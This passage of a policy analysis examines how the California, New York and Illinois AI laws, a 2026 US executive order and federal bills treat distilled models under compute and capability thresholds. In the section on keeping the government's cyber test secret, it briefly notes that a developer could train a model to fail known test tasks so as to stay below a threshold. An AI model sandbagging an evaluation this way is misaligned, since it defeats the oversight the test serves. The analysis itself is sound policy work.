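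The law still applies if a developer keeps the teacher in-house. The developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models, and generating training data for a student is internal use. This is clearer than the EU rule, under which the teacher's status depends on whether it is essential to a product or service. But the California assessment concerns what the teacher might do. Harm that the student later causes by itself would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because the incident must involve a frontier model.

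The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model parameters from theft. It does not have to describe any protection against outsiders training another model on a released model's answers.

Two provisions of SB 53 extend to smaller models. Frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold. The whistleblower protections are binding, and they cover smaller models because the section defines catastrophic risk using "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". An employee responsible for these risks at a frontier developer would therefore be protected from retaliation for warning the attorney general about a dangerous small model distilled from a larger one. SB 53 would not protect an employee of a company that makes only small models.

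### Reviewing the cutoff

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to pass another law. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

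The department can only recommend a new cutoff, and lawmakers would have to amend the law to adopt it. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure itself. The terms of the review also favour compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute cutoffs meet all three criteria fairly well, whereas a capability test gives no definite answer before training.

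Another obstacle is that the review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department could recommend a benchmark that covers an efficient model performing as well as the leading models. A student model that only matched last year's leaders would probably still fall outside the definition, as in the EU.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Singer as lead writer, says that early design choices, including which companies the rules should cover, will affect for years how California manages AI risks. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and calls for stronger evaluation of models and better information about serious incidents. If developers of small models don't have to report anything, the state will learn about those models mainly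 from outside researchers and voluntary reports, and it may lack the evidence to decide whether to extend the law.

In recommendations that Newsom's administration published that month, the state's own experts went further and called for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report, describes standards for major developers of advanced models. Whether a small company distilling a capable student model had any duties would depend on which scope applied.

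The recommendations are not binding. Starting on 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If legislators extend the shutdown power to small models, it will work best for those that run only on the developer's own computers.

### The same cutoff in Illinois and New York

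Illinois adopted the same definition of a frontier model in its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the law still does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

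The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws' focus on transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers design their own safety frameworks, but the fixed compute threshold that determines which developers need one can also become outdated. New York's amended law also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, although its original text had a separate provision for distilled models.

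## New York's repealed clause on distilled models

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered some models below 10^26 operations. It classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The legislature passed the act on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the text with wording from California's SB 53 and left out the distillation clause.

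New York often makes laws in two steps. Governor Hochul signs some bills only after lawmakers promise to change them through a second bill, called a chapter amendment (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act's chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

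The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul signed the postponement eight days later. On a literal reading, the distillation clause was in force for about a week. In December 2025, Berman and Oberfield expected enforcement to begin in spring 2026. Later law-firm summaries give only the 2027 date, and there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the clause.

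### The two definitions

Under the original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model also qualified if its developer produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met this test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

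The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or a larger model's output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the desired answer. The definition included training on text the larger model had written, even if the developer had no access to that model's probabilities. Training on answers bought from a closed model over the internet would therefore have counted as distillation.

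"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run, calculated at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed all of this and adopted California's definition and counting rule.

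| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models | Those that have trained, or started training, a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million the year before, including affiliates |
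| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment widened the law in one respect. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would not have met the original cost condition, but it now counts as a frontier model. Its developer has basic reporting duties even with little revenue.

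### Why lawmakers wrote the clause

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, explained the clause in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded before the bill passed. He called the clause largely a response to DeepSeek. He did not want the law to cover the first companies to build a dangerous model but miss others, especially overseas, that reached a similar level of risk by learning from that model. Without the clause, he said, the law would not cover anything like DeepSeek.

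Bores also accepted that the clause would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. He believed that V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which had not reached the cutoff of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's own report describes an R1 model as V3's teacher for reasoning, and R1 was even further below the cutoff. Bores meant the clause to cover a future case like DeepSeek's in which the teacher was above the cutoff.

### Why it disappeared

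Hochul's public reasons were general. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In the press release reproduced as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul), she said that building on California's law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning New York with California. None of these statements mentions distillation.

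In early December 2025, Hochul sent lawmakers a version of the bill with the whole text crossed out and replaced by SB 53's language, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. SB 53 had no distillation clause, so New York's disappeared. Lawmakers then had to win provisions back one at a time. They recovered the 72-hour deadline and got a new oversight office. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the test based on compute spending and the ban on unsafe releases among their losses but doesn't mention distillation, so the clause may not have been a priority.

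Other explanations are conjecture. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources guessed that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scared Hochul into the rewrite. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. Another source complained about the missing clause, "They just let China off the hook", but this opinion about the effect of removing the clause doesn't show why it was removed.

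Industry groups had objected to the clause or a similar one. Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and researchers, wrote to legislative leaders that companies might restrict open releases because of duties on AI "derived from frontier models". The group also claimed on a campaign page that an open-source developer would have to assess and reduce every potential risk of any smaller model distilled from its own.

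That has some basis, but it overstates what the act required. A large developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Some distilled students counted as frontier models, so the testing had to cover students that other people might make, but only those that cost more than $5 million and were about as capable as the teacher. The act also held a developer responsible for harm caused by other people only if its activities were a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm.

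In its letter, the AI Alliance also called operation counts a bad proxy for risk, since efficient small models already competed with the largest ones. This is a good argument against a law that uses only a compute cutoff, but a weaker one against this bill, because the distillation clause was an attempt to deal with that problem.

### Which students it would have covered

The invented student from the first section has 8 billion parameters and a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The teacher meets the operation test, and at any plausible price for compute, its training also cost more than $100 million. The student still has to meet the rest of the definition.

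The definition required the student model to be "smaller" than its teacher, so a student of equal size was clearly outside it. The act didn't say whether size meant total parameters, active parameters or something else. An 8-billion-parameter student is smaller on any measure, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and closed developers rarely publish the size of their models. If a company trained a model like K3 on a closed model's answers, nobody outside the closed model's developer could tell whether the definition applied.

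The student's capabilities also had to be similar to the teacher's, but the act set no test for similarity. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored seven to nine points below R1 on the three tests in DeepSeek's comparison, which a court might well call similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 29% in competition mathematics, compared with R1's 80%, which is not similar in any ordinary sense. Bores described the clause as covering students with similar and equally broad performance. Under that description, a student that matched its teacher in virology but was poor at everything else would fall outside the clause, even though the act was mainly concerned with models that help with weapons or commit crimes without human control.

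The phrase "supervised learning" also leaves out some methods. A developer can have the teacher grade the student's attempts and then use reinforcement learning to reward the good ones. The student learns from the teacher's judgement without having a correct answer to copy. DeepSeek-V4's final stage, in which specialist models judged text the main model had written, is hard to classify for the same reason.

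### Who had duties

The act placed its duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million distilling another company's frontier model into a student that performs almost as well. The student is a frontier model, but the start-up has no duties under the act because it hasn't spent enough to be a large developer.

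Spending on distilled models counted towards the $100 million threshold, so a company could in principle become a large developer through distillation alone. Bores gave the example of 20 distilled models at $5 million each. Spending on non-frontier models did not count. DeepSeek could have spent hundreds of millions on non-frontier models like V3, then distilled an American model for $6 million, and only the $6 million would have counted. Bores's test case, a future DeepSeek, was therefore covered only if it had already spent heavily on frontier models.

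He intended the threshold to be high. In the interview he repeated that a company below $100 million had no obligations under the bill, and he expected it to apply to a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says a developer must also have spent $5 million on a single model. The podcast's host read the earlier draft that way too, but the definition of a large developer in the text that passed has no such requirement.

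The clause would have mattered most for the big laboratories. A company that trained a frontier teacher and spent $6 million distilling it would also have needed a safety protocol for the student, with test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not legally have released the student if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If it had sold all its rights to the student, these duties would have passed to the buyer. Under the amended law, as in California, the company's duties cover the teacher and probably not the student.

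### Converting $5 million into operations

A cost floor can be turned into a number of operations with two assumptions, the price of a chip-hour and the useful speed of the chip. If p is the price in dollars and s is the number of useful operations a second, $5 million buys:

F = (5 × 10^6 / p) × 3600 × s

At $2 an hour and 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, that comes to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek assumed the $2 price for V3, and it is not a current market average. The act called for average published prices, but large customers often pay less. The table shows how much the result changes with a higher price and with Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations.

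| Assumption | What $5 million buys (FLOP) | Cost of the example student's training | Cost with the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | 3.6 × 10^24 | $0.7 million | $3.4 million |
| $4 an hour, same speed | 1.8 × 10^24 | $1.3 million | $6.9 million |
| $7 million for 10^25 operations | 7.1 × 10^24 | $0.3 million | $1.7 million |

The student's own training costs far less than $5 million in every row. Adding the cost of generating the teacher's text brings the total above that floor only if a chip-hour costs more than about $2.90. But the act counted only the "final training run", and the text is generated before that run starts. The natural reading therefore excludes the cost of the text, and the student stays below the floor at any of these prices.

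The same words cause trouble for students that start from an existing model. DeepSeek's distillation of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 2 × 10^21 operations, or less than $3,000 at $2 an hour. If the final training run means only the distillation, almost no student made this way would ever reach $5 million. Including Alibaba's earlier training would raise the cost to about $4.9 million, still just under the floor. (R1 was too small a teacher for the clause to apply in any case.)

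DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, slightly above the clause's cost floor. The floor was therefore about right for a model like V3, which was trained from scratch with help from a frontier teacher model, but much too high for the cheap student models that DeepSeek released a month later.

Like SB 1047's cost condition, the floor would have allowed more operations as computing became cheaper, and the act gave no agency the power to change it. More efficient training would also have let developers train a better student with the same number of operations. Both changes would have improved the most capable student below the floor.

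### What the amended law leaves open

New York's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. California's agencies have no comparable power. The office might ask large frontier developers for information about small models distilled from their frontier models, but a rule that applied the law to an unrelated company's distilled model would probably conflict with the statutory definition. From January 2028, the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

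By late November 2026, the state had opened its registration portal and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The definition of a frontier model had not changed since March.

### Counting the teacher's compute

New York's clause applied a separate, lower floor to a student model if its teacher was a frontier model, rather than adding the teacher's operations to the student's. Researchers have mostly proposed changing how operations are counted instead. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos discuss several ways to save training compute without losing capability, including reusing trained models, fine-tuning, expanding an existing model and using more compute for each answer. They warn that such techniques could become loopholes in the European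 and American thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting the compute used for teachers but not for openly available resources, and proposes a standard that would be harder for developers to game.

Both approaches would cover an expensive student of a closed frontier model, but they differ for cheap students. If the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations count in full, the example student is above every cutoff, and so is a much weaker model that someone spent $100 training on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. A full count therefore needs some minimum, such as New York's $5 million. A lower minimum, or one that included the base model and the generated text, would have covered more of the students that matter.

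Leaving out open resources is harder to judge. A developer can't reasonably be held responsible for the compute used to make everything it downloads, and anyone can already use an open teacher model directly, so distilling it may add little danger. But the student may run on an ordinary computer when the teacher needs a data centre, which makes the capability available to more people. A company could also publish its own teacher so that the teacher's compute no longer counts towards its students' totals, much as the European rules allow with generated text.

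### Unknown teachers and chains of students

Counting a teacher's compute requires knowing which model was the teacher. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, described reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "distillation attacks" by Chinese companies. In the most detailed report, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. These are the teacher companies' own findings about competitors, and the number of interactions doesn't show how much any student learned from them. But if the reports are right, a regulator could not rely on the students' developers to name their teachers, and would have to get the evidence from the companies whose models they used.

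Those interactions probably took little computing. If each one produced as many tokens as DeepSeek's average R1 training example, 16 million of them would total about 8.6 × 10^10 tokens. The hypothetical teacher would need 1.7 × 10^23 operations to generate them, less than 2% of the European cutoff. A rule that counted only text generation would therefore add little to the students' totals, while counting the teacher's training as well would put all three companies' students above 10^26.

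New York's test of whether the teacher was a frontier model is easier to apply than one based on the teacher's exact training compute, which developers of closed models seldom publish. The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, so a student's developer could often find out whether its teacher was one. These reports would not help with a teacher that its developer kept in-house.

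Much AI-written text also reaches developers without deliberate distillation, because people post chatbot answers on websites and other developers collect those pages. New York's definition mentioned any "output of a larger artificial intelligence model", which could include such text, although "applying" distillation suggests a deliberate act. The European guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, which avoids the question. The exclusion is practical because no developer could trace billions of web pages to the models that wrote them.

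The original New York clause also left out students of students, because it applied only if the teacher was a frontier model through its own compute and cost. If a company distilled a frontier model into one student for $6 million and used that student to train another, the first student would be a frontier model but the second would not, however good it was. Letting the status pass from student to student would fix this, but each generation would be harder to trace to the original, and after a few generations a large share of new models might have a frontier ancestor.

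A count that covers the whole chain must also handle loops. DeepSeek used V3 and R1 to make each other, so V3's total would include R1's training, which includes V3's pre-training again. Counting each operation only once in each model's total solves this, and V3's total hardly changes.

Counting the same teacher's compute toward twenty different students is less of a mistake than it sounds, because a threshold applies to each model separately and the twenty totals don't need to add up to the compute actually used. Double counting would matter if a law added up a company's spending. New York's $100 million test did that, but it counted only final training runs, so it included the teacher once.

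Dividing the teacher's training among its uses would avoid the repetition but would defeat the purpose. If the example teacher produced 10^15 tokens over its lifetime and the student trained on 10^12 of them, the student's share would be a thousandth, or 3 × 10^23 operations, which is less than the student's own training took. The share would also shrink each time someone else used the teacher, so a student could drop below a cutoff months after its release without changing.

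New York's requirement of similar capabilities would have distinguished between student models that learned a lot from their teacher and those that learned little, which a full count of compute doesn't do. But somebody would have had to test both the student and the teacher.

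## The 2026 US executive order: a trigger based on tested capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns capability testing to federal agencies. It has no compute threshold. A model qualifies by showing enough hacking ability in a classified test, so a small distilled model could qualify on the same terms as a large one. Few small distilled models are likely to qualify in practice, because developers choose whether to take part, the test covers only cyber skills, and the White House has told companies that open-weight models are excluded.

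The order was a reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic delayed a general release and gave the preview to about 150 organisations working on cyber defence. A draft of the order asked for 90 days' government access to such models, but Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks later called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

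### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to determine what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

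The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian systems. Read literally, the phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. Commentators mostly assume that the director decides about individual models.

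The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

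The section does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval requirement for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully. The order doesn't invoke a specific statute, whereas the 2023 order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act.

### One model's route through the process

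Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

| Stage | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The developer may ask whether the model is covered | How early to ask, and which agency |
| Testing | Agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities | Which agency runs the tests, and on which version of the model |
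| Decision | The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials | A deadline, written reasons and any appeal |
| Notice | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Whether the developer learns the result, and whether the public learns anything |
| Access | The developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model | When the 30 days start, and whether officials can ask for more |
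| Release | Trusted partners get the model early | Who qualifies, and how long they have it before everyone else |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, may do some of the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order could build on CAISI's existing ones. *What we know about US stress tests*, by Rozen and Godoy, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving CAISI early access to models, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft later did the same. CAISI also assesses whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, which the new benchmark does not cover.

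If the director decides that the model is covered, the company still has no duty under the order. It can refuse access and release the model the next day. The company has less choice about the label, however, because nothing stops the NSA from assessing a model that its developer never submitted. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can decline the programme but not the label.

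A model that falls short of the threshold goes on sale as planned. The order has no procedure for testing it again after its developer adds tools or trains it further, although either could improve its hacking ability considerably.

### Could a small model qualify?

The order refers to "AI models" and sets no minimum size, cost or training compute. The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter student from the first section could therefore reach the threshold if it learned enough about hacking from its teacher. Nobody would have to decide whether the teacher's operations count, or identify the teacher. A student that learned little would fall below the threshold, even if its teacher was covered.

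Unlike the EU's relative test, a capability threshold can also stay fixed while the best models improve. An American threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would cover any later model that reached that level. The government hasn't disclosed whether its threshold works this way. Politico reported, according to Semafor's *View*, that the vetting would focus on American developers' top-tier products and exempt lower-cost software. Since companies distil models largely to make them cheaper to run, that exemption could exclude many of the models that compute thresholds already miss.

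The exclusion of open-weight models removes many more models from the programme. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the White House told leading developers about the exclusion in August. DeepSeek's R1 students and every other open-weight model in this account would be outside the programme whatever they scored. The government can download and test such a model after release, but by then 30 days of early access has no purpose. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that the exclusion will be harder to defend if open models approach closed ones in cyber skills.

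Even the developer of a small closed model may never submit it for testing. A company that distilled someone else's model without permission has little reason to show it to the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to worry about how their own governments would view submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. Small American companies may not realise that the framework applies to them, and Campus Technology adds that they have fewer resources for a classified review. Large laboratories already have security staff and government contacts.

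The test is also limited because it measures only hacking ability. A student model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify, and neither would a specialised biological model like ESM3. The 2023 order at least had a separate cutoff for biological models, though it defined them badly.

### After the August deadline

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. Officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to *AI OVERSIGHT* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), one official described the tests in general terms, saying they examine whether a model can find vulnerabilities and penetrate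 outside networks.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development (A/B testing) without government interference, and that the White House agreed. Representatives of the three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and others, then met officials to discuss the framework, but the White House announced no agreements.

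On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to developers about carrying out the order. He did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov, he also did not say whether the process was fully running or whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. Kosiba also spoke about the agency's wish to use the best models in its own work, which gives the NSA a reason to want early access besides finding out whether a model is dangerous.

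CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. No designation seems to have become public by early December.

But the agencies have been assessing some cyber capabilities with developers. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office confirmed that American AI companies had recently made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They concluded that these discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The article mentions neither a covered model nor a benchmark result, so it is weak evidence that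 the order's process is working.

The next day, officials met six companies about a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies' commitments, including hiring external auditors by the end of 2026. These commitments apply only to companies that signed, so they don't cover a small developer outside the group.

### Pressure outside the framework

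Events in June made several critics doubt that participation was voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had reportedly learned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which supports the administration's approach, says that Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June and removed those on Fable, the weaker public version, on 30 June.

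OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said the government had asked for the limited launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, although the two think tanks differ politically.

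Neither case used the order's own designation process, which agencies were still designing. But a large American laboratory will remember both when it decides whether to submit its next model. A foreign developer, or a start-up whose model officials haven't noticed, is under much less pressure. Such coercion would get companies that officials already know about to submit their models, but it would do little to find capable small models elsewhere.

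### Why keep the test secret?

The order tests directly for hacking ability, the reason for concern about Mythos, instead of inferring it from the size of a training run. Defenders of the order are right to count this in its favor. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for detecting when a model crosses a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for review than the 2023 order.

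There are also sound reasons not to publish the test. Campus Technology notes that its tasks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them without making it better at hacking in general, or to fail them and stay below the threshold. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of what new models can do is strategically useful for both attack and defence, so a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

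These arguments support hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact scores needed, but not the list of eligible kinds of model, the length of a review or the way to appeal. The framework document isn't classified, so the government is keeping it private by choice, not because the test is secret.

### Knowing in advance who is covered

A developer can calculate its training compute before a run begins, but under the order it may not know whether its model is covered until the government tests it. Ropes & Gray points out that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Developers can ask about coverage during development, which helps, but only those that suspect their model might qualify will do so. Publishing the criteria would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because capability is hard to predict from a training plan.

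De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public screen alongside the classified test. She bases it on export controls, under which governments published the encryption key lengths that triggered a review but kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, the screen could be a compute figure or a description of a capability, such as automating a certain kind of attack. Anyone can read off the length of a key, but a developer has to run tests to find out what its model can do, so compute is the closer equivalent. However, a compute screen would let the distilled student through before anyone tested it. De Mooy recognises that low-compute training can get around a compute figure, and wants regulators to pair any screen with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on material changes after training.

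She also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons for decisions and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of these measures would reveal test questions.

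Five Democratic senators asked the administration similar questions on 3 August, including which agencies decide and whether independent experts take part. They warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. That risk is greater when the review exempts open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones.

### Checking the government's decisions

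Outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark measures what it should or whether the NSA applies it evenly. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where published criteria and records let courts, journalists and independent experts review decisions. De Mooy says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, which people could have compared with the classified results.

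A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside check, the agency might burden a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The memo recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing, since they don't depend on money from AI companies. For each standard, a centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision.

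The memo roughly estimates a cost of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would be independent of the developers but less clearly independent of the government, since the agencies carrying out the order sponsor them. They could catch technical mistakes but would be poorly placed to expose political favouritism. They would also test only the models that developers submitted.

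The choice of trusted partners raises a similar worry, because early access is commercially valuable. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have been approved, with no published criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its role against companies it is in conflict with. The memo proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria after public comment, so that a small utility could see whether it qualifies.

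### Models kept inside the company

The 30-day period comes before release to partners, so a model the developer never plans to release may not go through it. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the models large laboratories used internally were about two months ahead of their public ones. Employees could misuse such a model and foreign spies could steal it, possibly before the government knew it existed.

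The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but it is unclear whether officials would test a model at that stage. This matters for distillation because a company could use a powerful teacher model in-house and sell only the student. The teacher would not be due for release, and the student might count as an exempt lower-cost product.

The institute offers three remedies. The agencies could interpret the voluntary framework as including internal models, the president could require top companies to submit those models for testing, or companies could regularly report their internal capabilities, perhaps monthly. Under the first two, a developer would have to give access as soon as a model matched or beat the best one otherwise available within the company. That rule would cover the unreleased teacher but probably not the student, which is usually a little worse. Regular reports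 could cover both teacher and student if they listed every model above a given score instead of only the company's best. The institute also wants similar benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models are advanced enough.

The order lacks the legal basis to make access compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It lists mandatory testing of certain models as one option for Congress. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, subject to disclosure and court review. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but *November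 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form it will take is still unclear.

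## Federal proposals of 2026: a lower cutoff and company size

Executive Order 14409 lets developers refuse testing, so binding federal rules would have to come from Congress. The main bills and drafts of 2026 mostly go back to counting operations. Some keep California's cutoff of 10^26, others reportedly lower it to 10^25, and several also include criteria based on how much the developer earns or spends.

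### What each proposal covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years and require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the draft's definition of a frontier model matches California's.

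The sponsors then split up the 269-page draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

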